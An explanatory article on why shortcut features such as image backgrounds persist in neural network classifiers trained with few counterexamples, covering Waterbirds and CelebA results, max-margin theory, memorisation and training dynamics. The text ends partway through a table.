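# Why shortcut features persist in neural network classifiers trained on few counterexamples

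## Shortcuts, counterexamples and what it means for a feature to survive training

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Engineers usually don't write its rules by hand, but train a neural network, which is a very large adjustable formula, on pictures that people have already labelled. The network learns whatever rules happen to fit those pictures, and some of those rules may have no real bearing on the label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In their standard example, a network is trained to tell cows from camels, and most cows in the training pictures stand on grass while most camels stand on sand. The network can label nearly every one of these pictures correctly from the colour of the ground, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) calls a "simple cheat".

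*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case like this example, using a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident tags included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For a third photograph, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These photographs illustrate the failure, but three are too few to establish how often it happens, or even that the scenery caused it.

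In this example the animal's body is the *core feature* because it determines the correct label wherever anyone uses the classifier. The ground is a *shortcut feature*, or *shortcut*, because it goes with the label in most of the training data without determining it. Many papers use the term "spurious feature" instead, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous. The shortcut points to the correct label in a *majority example*, such as a cow on grass, and to the wrong label in a *counterexample*, such as a cow on sand. Counterexamples are also called minority, leftover or bias-conflicting examples. Their share of the training data is *q*, so with 950 majority examples and 50 counterexamples, *q* is 5%.

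Those 50 pictures usually don't stop the network from using the ground as a shortcut, even though no rule about the ground alone can fit them and training pushes the network to fit every picture.

### From features to logits to loss

A network turns the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, its internal features. To score a label, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight belonging to that label and adds up the results. This score is the label's *logit*. To get probabilities, the classifier raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. The *margin*, *m*, is the correct label's logit minus the other label's. The probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and a negative margin means a wrong answer.

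Classifiers are usually trained to reduce cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For two labels, the loss equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. It is large when the classifier is confidently wrong and shrinks towards zero, without reaching it, as the margin grows. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss over the training examples, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. *Standard training* means this procedure with no correction for shortcuts.

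Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clearly visible cow's body adds 3 to the cow classifier's cow logit and a camel's body adds 3 to its camel logit. Grass adds 2 to the cow logit and sand adds 2 to the camel logit.

| Picture | Cow logit | Camel logit | Margin | Probability of "cow" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Cow on sand | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
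| Half-hidden cow on sand | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0.974 |

In both of the lower rows, the sand contributes 2 units of *misleading evidence*, the amount that a shortcut adds to the logit of an incorrect label. The classifier is still correct when the whole cow is in view, but when half the cow is behind a rock, the same 2 units make it answer "camel".

The shortcut's harm on counterexamples barely shows in the average loss. If *q* is 5% and every animal is in full view, the average is 0.022. Removing the ground's contribution and keeping only the body's 3 units raises it to 0.049. At this strength of core feature, the shortcut lowers the average loss until *q* reaches about 14%. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as an easy signal that "barely hurts the loss"; here it reduces the loss. But a classifier in which the body adds 5 units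 and the ground adds nothing is better than either, with a loss of 0.007 on every picture, including counterexamples. The shortcut is therefore useful during training but unnecessary once the body's contribution is large enough.

Real networks don't necessarily add up evidence this neatly, but at least one comes close. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) compared a bird classifier's logits on three versions of each test picture: the original, the bird on plain grey, and the background without the bird. The logits for the bird alone and the background alone summed to roughly the logit for the original.

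### Waterbirds and CelebA

Those birds come from Waterbirds, one of two image datasets that provide much of the evidence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often against land and water backgrounds.

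The same team took their second task from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The pictures are unedited, so the correlation between the two was already in the collection. Each dataset has four groups, one for every combination of label and shortcut. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training counts, from which the shares can be calculated.

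| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

For Waterbirds, *q* is 5% (240 counterexamples among 4,795 pictures). CelebA fits the cow-and-camel pattern less neatly. Only 24% of the women are blond, so a woman's face does not make "blond" the likelier label. The strong association is between being a man and not being blond, since only 2% of the men are blond. The counterexamples that matter are therefore the blond men, which makes *q* 0.9%, or 5.7% among blond people only. Pairing "woman" with "blond" and counting the dark-haired women as well would give a *q*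 of 45%, and counterexamples would not be rare.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the network classifies least accurately. After standard training, the networks of Sagawa and colleagues had average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 41.1%. On the training pictures, the worst-group accuracies were 100% and 99.9%. The networks had fitted the counterexamples they trained on but often misclassified new ones of the same kind, which suggests *memorisation*, or fitting an example through details peculiar to it. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that large networks do worst on the smallest groups, waterbirds on land and blond men.

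The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a solid finding, but a difference of a few points between two papers may mean nothing. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so each one changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Training settings matter much more. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one type of network on Waterbirds under eight settings and got worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%, while the average stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. Results also depend on which version of Waterbirds a paper used, since *AIM* (2025) describes a second common version with no counterexamples in its training set.

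### Three senses of survival

To claim that a shortcut survives training can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim about a shortcut's survival is that the network still represents it, meaning that its internal features contain enough information to tell, for example, grass from sand. This can be tested by training a second, simple classifier to recover the background from those features. Success shows that the information is present, but is only weak evidence that the network's answers depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network can represent a core feature without using it, and the same can be true of a shortcut. They stacked two handwritten digits in one picture, with an easy pair (0 or 1) on top as the shortcut and a harder pair (7 or 9) below as the core feature. When the top digit agreed with the label in every training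 picture, the network relied on the top digit and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a simple classifier could recover the bottom digit from the network's features with 99% accuracy, and with 92.5% accuracy even when the network had been trained on the top digits alone.

A stronger claim is that the shortcut still adds to the logit of a wrong label. To test this, the experimenter has to change the background while keeping the animal fixed, and measure how much the logits change. Accuracy alone would not reveal this effect, because the classifier labels the fully visible cow on sand correctly despite 2 units of misleading evidence.

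The strongest claim is that the shortcut still decides the answer on at least some pictures. Testing it requires counting errors on new counterexamples, but a low worst-group accuracy is not enough by itself to establish it. In another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture scored 73.8% on its worst group, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. This gain does not prove that the network relied on the shortcut, because a network trained only on grey-background birds scored just 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures. That network had no backgrounds to learn from, so its errors presumably came from unfamiliar scenery. A better comparison is with a network trained on the same birds with the correlation between bird and background removed, which scored 91.9%. The correlation is the main difference between that network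 and the one that scored 73.8%.

A shortcut must be represented in the network to contribute to a logit, and it must contribute to a logit to decide the answer. But a network can represent a shortcut without using it in any logit, and a shortcut that does contribute may not decide the answer. Evidence that a network can still tell land from water therefore does not establish whether a land background still lowers the "waterbird" logit.

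### When the core feature is enough

Whether a shortcut's survival is surprising depends on how well the core feature predicts the label. Suppose many of the animal pictures are so blurred that the body could belong to either species. The ground then provides information that the body does not, so the best possible classifier for the training data would use it. More training or more data of the same kind would not remove the shortcut.

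Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, calculated how much a classifier should rely on a shortcut when both the shortcut and the core feature are noisy. They used a simplified linear model with squared error in place of cross-entropy. Let *c*² be the variance of the noise between the core feature and the label, and *s*² the variance of the noise in the shortcut. The best solution on the training data gives the core feature a share *s*²/(*c*² + *s*²) of the weight and the shortcut the rest. With equal noise, each gets half. If the core feature's noise variance is four times the shortcut's, the core feature gets a fifth. Because the best solution can use the shortcut, Hermann and colleagues count reliance on it as bias only where it exceeds that of a statistically optimal classifier. This bias can be large, and they explain it by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, how often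 it agrees with the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Their networks sometimes relied more on a less predictive feature because it was more available.

When *c*² is zero in the formula, the shortcut's share is also zero. Ye and colleagues place Waterbirds in this noiseless case, with 0% noise in the core feature and 5% in the shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take the same view of both datasets, since the bird's body determines the label in one and hair colour determines it in the other. Once the core feature is known, the shortcut adds no information about the label, so the best classifier for the training data ignores it. That classifier remains the best when the correlation disappears or reverses.

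So the usual explanation, that the network uses the shortcut because it helps prediction, does not apply here. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a dataset that contains only four distinct points. The core feature is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the shortcut is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier gives the core feature a weight *a* and the shortcut a weight *b*, and answers "cow" when the weighted sum is positive. The margin is this sum for cows and its negative for camels, so it is *a* + *b* for majority examples and *a* − *b* for counterexamples. The *max-margin classifier*, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1, has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Any positive *b* lowers the margin on the counterexamples, and *a*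 then has to grow to compensate. This is true for any *q* above zero, so one cow on sand and one camel on grass would be enough to reduce the shortcut's weight to zero, however large the dataset.

Neither image dataset is quite that clean. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the original labels were wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested a network on birds with grey backgrounds, and it still misclassified 4.5% of its worse class. Seeing water might help with birds like those. But a few per cent of difficult birds cannot explain a 40% error rate on the worst group. Waterbirds has 240 counterexamples covering both of the combinations that the four-point argument needs, and the networks fit all of them in training, yet their answers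 still depend on the background.

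## Theory of the final classifier: why the cheapest solution keeps the shortcut

In the four-point dataset, one cow on sand and one camel on grass are enough to bring the shortcut's weight to zero. Unlike those four points, photographs vary in how hard the animal is to recognise, and each has accidental details of its own. Either difference can let a classifier that uses the shortcut reach the required margins with smaller weights than one that relies on the core feature alone. Smaller weights matter even though standard training puts no explicit limit on them.

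### How training comes to favour small weights

Suppose the training data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some fixed weighting of the features gives every training example a positive margin. Doubling all the weights then doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best, and the weights keep growing throughout training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this rescaling doesn't change any of the classifier's answers. The answers depend only on the proportions between the weights, called their direction.

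Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent moves the direction of the weights ever closer to that of the max-margin classifier. This happens because examples with small margins pull much harder on the weights than examples with large ones. Once a margin *m* is fairly large, the pull is roughly proportional to e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a margin of 10. Doubling the weights doubles these margins to 10 and 20 and raises the ratio to about 22,000. Late in training, almost all change comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and the weights grow in the direction that raises those margins. After *t* steps, the weights are approximately log *t* times the max-margin weights.

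The size of a set of weights here is the square root of the sum of their squares. Finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the direction in which weights of a fixed size make the smallest margin as large as possible. If weights of size 5 are needed in some direction for a smallest margin of 1, weights of size 1 in that direction give a smallest margin of 0.2.

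Duplicating a training example adds no new condition for the margins to meet, so the max-margin classifier doesn't depend on how often each example occurs. Ten copies of every cow on grass would lower *q* without changing the limit. In this theory, *q* matters only because it affects which counterexamples the training set contains. Puli and colleagues note that giving counterexamples extra weight in the loss doesn't change the limit either, whereas discarding majority examples can. Sagawa and colleagues found the same difference in practice with models large enough to fit all the training data. Extra weight for the minority groups failed, but discarding majority examples worked.

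The loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, but the distance from the max-margin direction falls only as 1/log *t*, so a classifier with a tiny training loss can still be far from that direction. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that this delay can itself prolong the use of a shortcut. The theorem is also best supported for plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues trained a classifier on a small artificial dataset with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and after two million passes through the data it ended in a different direction. Puli and colleagues, who used Adam for their own image experiments, cite later proofs that it has a similar max-margin bias.

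### Few counterexamples, and fewer hard ones

Suppose the core feature measures how clearly the animal's body shows, with positive values for cows and negative values for camels. It is 1 for a cow in full view and 0.2 for a cow mostly behind a rock, and −1 and −0.2 for camels in the same positions. The shortcut feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The training set has both fully visible and mostly hidden cows on grass, but its few cows on sand are all in full view. Likewise, it has both kinds of camels on sand, but its few camels on grass are all in full view.

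As before, the classifier gives the core feature a weight *a* and the shortcut a weight *b*. Without the shortcut it needs *a* = 5, because the mostly hidden cow on grass would otherwise have a margin below 1. The max-margin classifier uses *a* = 1.67 and *b* = 0.67, which reduces the size of its weights from 5 to 1.8.

| Picture | In the training set? | Margin, core feature alone | Margin, max-margin classifier |
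|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in full view on grass | Yes | 5 | 2.33 |
| Mostly hidden cow on grass | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Cow in full view on sand | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Mostly hidden cow on sand | No | 1 | −0.33 |

The max-margin classifier keeps the shortcut and misclassifies the last picture without memorising anything, even though the core feature determines the label perfectly and the training set contains counterexamples. Adding just one mostly hidden cow on sand and one matching camel on grass would bring the weights back to *a* = 5 and *b* = 0. The shortcut survives here because the training set lacks *hard* counterexamples, and a training set with few counterexamples is less likely to include any hard ones.

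Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this argument, starting from an observation about handwritten digits. They split the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and passed each image through a fixed layer of random weights, which gave enough features to separate the classes linearly. They then found the smallest weights on these features that classified the training images with a margin of at least 1. The more images the training set contained, the larger these weights had to be. The same happened with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They suspect that a larger sample includes rarer and harder examples, but they assume the pattern without proving it.

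Now add a shortcut that takes the value +1 or −1. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest weights that fit the whole training set without the shortcut, and ‖w_min‖ the size of the smallest weights that fit only the counterexamples without it. Because counterexamples are few, ‖w_min‖ is smaller. A classifier can pay the full price, ‖w_all‖. Alternatively, it can use the shortcut for the majority examples and pay only about ‖w_min‖, plus a little for the shortcut itself, to get the counterexamples right. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two sizes a *geometric skew*. With *r* = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, they proved that the max-margin classifier's weight *b* on the shortcut satisfies

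1 − 2√*r* ≤ *b* ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

| *r* = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ | *b* is at least | *b* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 99 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | no useful bound | 0.11 |
| 1 | no useful bound | 0 |

When *r* is close to 0, *b* is close to 1 or larger. Switching from the usual background to the other then lowers the margin by about 2 or more, so an example with a margin of 1 falls to about −1 or lower and is misclassified. When *r* is close to 1, fitting the counterexamples takes weights nearly as large as fitting the whole dataset does. Using the shortcut then barely reduces the size of the weights, and *b* has to be close to 0. In the four-point dataset, a single weight of 1 on the core feature fits either the counterexamples or the whole set, so *r* is exactly 1 and *b* is 0.

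Between the extremes, the bounds are loose. At *r* = 0.25, they allow any shortcut weight from 0 to 3. Nagarajan and colleagues intended them to show the direction of the effect, not its exact size, and their proof supports a tighter lower bound, with *r*² in place of *r* under the root and a small added term. In the example with the hidden cows, where *r* = 0.2, the simpler bound gives *b* ≥ 0.11 and the tighter one gives *b* ≥ 0.55. The true value is 0.67.

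The lower bound also requires that the weights that fit the counterexamples not put any other example on the wrong side. The shortcut must also be strong enough, or the core feature must require large enough weights, for the substitution to reduce the total weight norm. These conditions are mild. A more serious limitation, raised by Puli and colleagues, is that a positive *b* need not cause any errors. They constructed a case in which the shortcut has a positive weight and the classifier is still right on every test example. They also objected that the theorem doesn't distinguish a classifier's reliance on the core feature from its reliance on accidental details. With thousands of random features per digit, small weights might fit a few counterexamples through the shapes of the digits or through quirks of those particular images, and ‖w_min‖ is the same either way.

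### Why memorising a few examples is cheap

Puli and colleagues modeled the accidental details explicitly. Each training example is a list of *d* numbers. One is the core feature, which equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is the shortcut, which has size *B* and the same sign as the label in all but a share *q* of the examples. The remaining *d* − 2 numbers are random noise, drawn afresh for each example and unrelated to its label. These represent whatever distinguishes one photograph from all others, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

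Without the noise, this is the four-point dataset. Puli and colleagues note that an earlier analysis with no noise concluded that training learns only the core feature. With the noise, a classifier can still ignore both noise and shortcut, put a weight of 1 on the core feature, and give every example a margin of exactly 1. Measured by the sum of its squared weights, this solution has size 1.

The alternative starts with a weight of 1/*B* on the shortcut, which gives each majority example a margin of 1 and adds only 1/*B*² to the squared norm of the weights. Each counterexample then has a margin of −1 and needs 2 more, which weights on the noise can supply. These weights are the sum of the *k* counterexamples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label, with the sum scaled by 2/*d*. Before scaling, a counterexample's score includes the dot product of its noise with itself, which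 is about *d*, so scaling raises its margin by about 2. For every other example, the dot products are between unrelated random vectors and mostly cancel. They typically leave about √(*kd*) before scaling, so those margins change by only about 2√(*k*/*d*).

The noise weights add about 4*k*/*d* to the squared norm of the classifier's weights, where *k* is the number of counterexamples and *d* is the number of values in each example. With 10 counterexamples, 100,000 values per example and a shortcut of size 100, the squared norm is 0.0004 from the noise weights plus 0.0001 from the shortcut weight, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the core feature. The noise weights change the output on majority examples by only about 0.02, which is negligible.

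The proof also has to rule out classifiers that combine the core feature with memorisation, and a rough count shows why these need larger weights. A classifier with a small weight norm can put only a little weight on the core feature, and if it relies on the shortcut no more than on the core feature, the shortcut can't contribute much either. The noise must then supply nearly the whole margin for all *n* training examples instead of for the *k* counterexamples. Memorising *n* examples to a margin of 1 adds about *n*/*d* to the squared weight norm, and memorising *k* examples to a margin of 2 adds about 4*k*/*d*, so using the shortcut keeps the norm smaller as long as counterexamples are a small enough minority.

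The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the core feature does (*Bb* > *a*), provided that *n* is large enough and

- *k* is below *n*/10,
- *d* is at least C₁ *k* log(3*n*), so that the noise of different examples hardly overlaps,
- *B* is above C₂√(*d*/*k*), so that the shortcut is almost free.

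This is a much stronger conclusion than showing that the shortcut has a positive weight. On a new counterexample, the core feature and the shortcut together contribute *a* − *Bb*, which is negative. The memorised noise doesn't help, because the new example has different noise, whose effect is as likely to be positive as negative. Accuracy on new counterexamples therefore can't exceed 50%. On the training counterexamples, the memorised noise outweighs this negative sum, so the classifier gets all of them right. The same gap between training and new counterexamples occurs in Waterbirds and CelebA.

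However, the conditions are extremely demanding with the constants from the proof. C₂ is about 0.7, but C₁ is about 5.6 million. For 1,000 training examples, about 100 of them counterexamples, the guarantee requires more than 4 billion numbers per example and a shortcut more than 4,000 times as strong as the core feature. A tighter proof might need far less, but the current theorem establishes only that the effect exists, not that it occurs in datasets of ordinary proportions.

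### What the simulation adds

For ordinary proportions, the evidence comes from a simulation in which Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with *d* = 300, *B* = 10 and *q* = 10%. The classifier got every training example right, and its training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹. It was right on about 90% of new majority examples but only about 30% of new counterexamples. On a test set where 90% of the examples were counterexamples, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data, whereas a classifier that used only the core feature would have scored 100%.

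It is unclear whether the max-margin bias explains this result, because the simulation is far outside the conditions of the theorem. With 100 counterexamples and 300 numbers per example, 4*k*/*d* is about 1.3, so the construction from the proof would have a larger weight norm than a classifier that uses only the core feature. Some mixture of core feature, shortcut and noise could have a smaller norm than either, but it might not rely mainly on the shortcut. The classifier may also have been far from the max-margin direction when training stopped, since the loss can become tiny long before the direction settles. The simulation shows that standard training can end up relying on a shortcut even when a perfect core feature is available, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the limit of training or the slow approach to it.

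Penalising large weights helped only a little when Puli and colleagues tested it on a similar dataset with *d* = 800. The best penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it. A penalty might be expected to discourage memorisation, which uses many weights that the core feature doesn't need. But they suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours the shortcut even more, because a feature of size 10 produces ten times as much margin per unit of weight as the core feature. A small neural network with one layer of 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with *d* = 100, also failed. Its training loss fell below 10⁻¹⁰, but its accuracy on the reversed test set stayed below 40%.

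### Does the model have to be oversized?

Many accounts attribute shortcut learning to *overparameterisation*, which means having more adjustable weights than training examples. This is plausible because a model with enough spare weights can memorise any training set. Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model of this kind and attributed its shortcut learning to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the counterexamples, whereas one that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every example on which that feature is misleading.

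Puli and colleagues dispute that overparameterisation is necessary. They point out that in the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues, the shortcut still carries information about the label when the core feature is known, so even the best possible classifier would use it. The linear models that Nagarajan and colleagues studied have a perfect core feature but more weights than examples. The simulation also has a perfect core feature, but only 300 weights for 1,000 examples. More generally, by a corollary to the theorem, if *d* is any fixed fraction τ of *n*, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature whenever *k* is below both *n*/10 and τ*n*/(C₁ log(3*n*)).

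The huge constant also limits this corollary. With C₁ at 5.6 million, a training set needs more than 100 million examples before the corollary allows even one counterexample. The corollary still refutes, in principle, the claim that shortcut learning with a perfect core feature *requires* more weights than examples, but the practical evidence against that claim comes from the simulation.

The disagreement is also narrower than it seems. The memorisation in the proof depends on having many more weights than counterexamples, and a model can meet that condition with fewer weights than training examples. Spare capacity still matters, but it should be compared with the number of counterexamples rather than with *n*. Experiments on model size would need to test whether larger networks actually rely more on shortcuts.

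### What carries over to deep networks

In all of these theorems, the features are fixed in advance and training only sets their weights. A deep network also learns its features, so the results apply to it directly only in special cases. Soudry and colleagues identify one, in which the earlier layers stop changing at some point and their output is linearly separable. The last layer is then an ordinary linear classifier and tends towards the max-margin solution for those features. They also extend the result to several classes with cross-entropy loss.

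More of the theory carries over to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by some power of that constant. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) lists one such analysis for networks with a single hidden layer (Chizat and Bach) and another for deep networks (Lyu and Li). According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li also found that margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights in experiments on two standard image datasets. Soudry and colleagues had seen related behaviour in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the size of the weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the training error had already fallen to 1.2% by pass 100. These observations fit a slow increase in margins, but they don't show which features produce it.

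A network with small weights overall can still use its features in many different ways. Soudry and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear in general how a preference for small weights translates into a preference for particular functions, and that non-linear networks have many equivalent max-margin solutions. In the linear models, the theorist chooses *B*, which determines how much margin the shortcut gives per unit of weight. None of these theorems derives the corresponding quantity for a network from the images. That quantity would depend on how easily the layers can compute "grass" or "bird" from pixels, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

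Some evidence suggests that the geometric argument applies beyond linear models. Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 pictures, and its colour correlated with the class only during training. The accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, fell by at least 10 percentage points when this correlation changed. They connect the drop with their finding that the network needed larger weights to fit larger portions of CIFAR-10. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) more formally relates overparameterised non-linear models to linear regression with a penalty on the weights. Its main result is a trade-off between reliance on the shortcut and prediction error on data like the training data. This result concerns shortcuts that help prediction, so it does not explain why a network would keep one that does not improve prediction.

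### Features with no correlation at all

A rival account holds that linear theories leave out the most important cause. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved that a non-linear network can learn background features that have no correlation with the label. Each picture in their model contains core features and background features. The core features have a sign that depends on the label, and they determine the label perfectly. The background features are always positive in training and equally common in both classes, so there is no shortcut to learn and *q* is in effect 50%.

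In a linear network, a picture from one class pushes the weight on a background feature up, a picture from the other class pushes it down, and the two effects cancel. But most modern networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, and a unit's weights don't change in response to a picture for which it outputs zero. Zhang and colleagues showed that during training many units start responding almost exclusively to one class. Pictures from that class keep pushing the background weights up, and pictures from the other class don't push them back down. The units therefore accumulate background features along with core features, even with a penalty on large weights. If the background values later turn negative, they lower the input to these units and can switch them off, which also removes the core feature's contribution. The error is near zero on data like the training data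 but remains large on data with this shift. The same proof yields no such effect without the non-linearity, so a purely linear theory can't predict it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with real networks are suggestive but less conclusive. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal features of existing image networks of the same design, such as CLIP, which performs unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the remaining gap, because any shortcuts in the original's features should affect original and copy alike. But a copy could also match those features by using cues that correlate with them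 only in its training pictures, which would be shortcut learning with the original's features as the target instead of the labels. They found more direct evidence by adding red pixels unrelated to the label to CIFAR-10 pictures. Visualisations of the features that a ResNet learned from these pictures showed clear differences in colour.

Feature contamination doesn't explain the central problem with Waterbirds. In the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, removing the correlation between bird and background prevented most of the worst-group errors, but it should have made little difference if contamination were the main cause. The harm also differs, because a contaminated unit loses evidence for the correct label when the background is unfamiliar, whereas a land background in Waterbirds is familiar and counts as evidence for "landbird". The theory better fits their finding that a network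 trained only on grey backgrounds also did poorly on ordinary pictures, although grey had never been correlated with either kind of bird.

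## Theory of training over time: how the pressure to remove a shortcut fades

The max-margin classifier is what training would approach if it never ended. Engineers stop after a finite number of steps, and by then the counterexamples may barely be reducing the shortcut's weight. The trained network can therefore keep a shortcut even on the four-point dataset, where the max-margin classifier gives it no weight.

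### Where the two pulls cancel

Consider the weight from sand to the camel logit, and let the sand feature be 1 in a picture with sand and 0 otherwise. The weight supports the correct label for a camel on sand and the wrong label for a cow on sand. Multiplied by the number of training pictures, the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to this weight is

(sum of P(camel) over cows on sand) − (sum of [1 − P(camel)] over camels on sand).

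Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient. Each cow on sand therefore lowers the weight by the probability that the classifier wrongly gives to "camel", and each camel on sand raises it by the probability that the classifier still gives to other labels. The weight stops changing when the total decrease equals the total increase.

Suppose the training set has 990 camels and 10 cows, all on sand, and the classifier gives each camel a 0.1% probability of being a cow. Each camel's upward push on the sand weight is only 0.001, but there are 99 camels for every cow, so their total push is 0.99. The cows balance it if the classifier still gives each of them a 9.9% probability of being a camel. At that point the classifier labels all 1,000 pictures correctly, yet lowering the weight on sand would raise the average loss.

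### The four-point dataset, step by step

In the four-point dataset, let *u* be the core feature's contribution to the margin and *s* the shortcut's, which are the weights *a* and *b* from before. Majority examples have a margin of *u* + *s* and counterexamples *u* − *s*, so the two pulls on the shortcut cancel when

(1 − *q*)/(1 + e^(*u*+*s*)) = *q*/(1 + e^(*u*−*s*)).

If the classifier hasn't learned the core feature, *u* is 0 and the solution is *s* = ln((1 − *q*)/*q*). At this value, the classifier's confidence equals the shortcut's actual success rate, as expected when it can use only the ground. When *u* is large, the 1s in the denominators become negligible and *s* approaches half that value. For *q* = 1%, *s* falls from 4.60 to 2.30.

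| Core contribution *u* | Settled shortcut contribution *s* | Margin on counterexamples | Wrong-label probability on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | −4.60 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 3.65 | −2.65 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 2.92 | −0.92 | 71.6% |
| 2.64 | 2.64 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 2.39 | 1.61 | 16.6% |
| 8 | 2.30 | 5.70 | 0.3% |

The counterexamples become correct once *u* passes ½ ln((2 − 3*q*)/*q*), which is about 2.64 here. From then on the core feature outweighs the shortcut, but the shortcut still takes 2.30 off the margin of every counterexample, and swapping grass for sand changes the margin by 4.60. Further training raises *u* but barely changes *s*, because majority examples and counterexamples both push *u* up while their opposing effects on *s* cancel.

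Memorising the training counterexamples makes this worse, because it lowers the wrong-label probability that was holding the shortcut down. If memorisation raises their margins by an extra amount *m*, and all margins are large, the shortcut settles at *s* = ½ ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) + *m*/2. At *q* = 1%, an *m* of 6 would raise *s* from 2.30 to 5.30. The training counterexamples would still gain 3 units of margin overall, but new counterexamples would lose 3, because the memorised details don't help them.

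The table assumes that *s* settles before *u* changes much, which is reasonable when the network learns the shortcut far more easily than the core feature. If the two are equally easy to learn, the network may never misclassify the counterexamples.

### Learning both features at once

Nagarajan and colleagues solved that second case exactly, for a classifier that starts with both weights at zero and takes infinitely small steps. They used the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves like cross-entropy once margins are large. After training for a time *t*,

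*u* + *s* = ln(1 + 2(1 − *q*)*t*) and *u* − *s* = ln(1 + 2*qt*).

The margin on counterexamples, *u* − *s*, is positive from the start. The shortcut's contribution rises towards ½ ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), the same value as in the last rows of the table above, and never comes down. Only its size relative to the core feature falls. For *q* = 1%:

| Training time *t* | *u* | *s* | *s*/*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
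| 10 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.20 | 2.10 | 0.66 |
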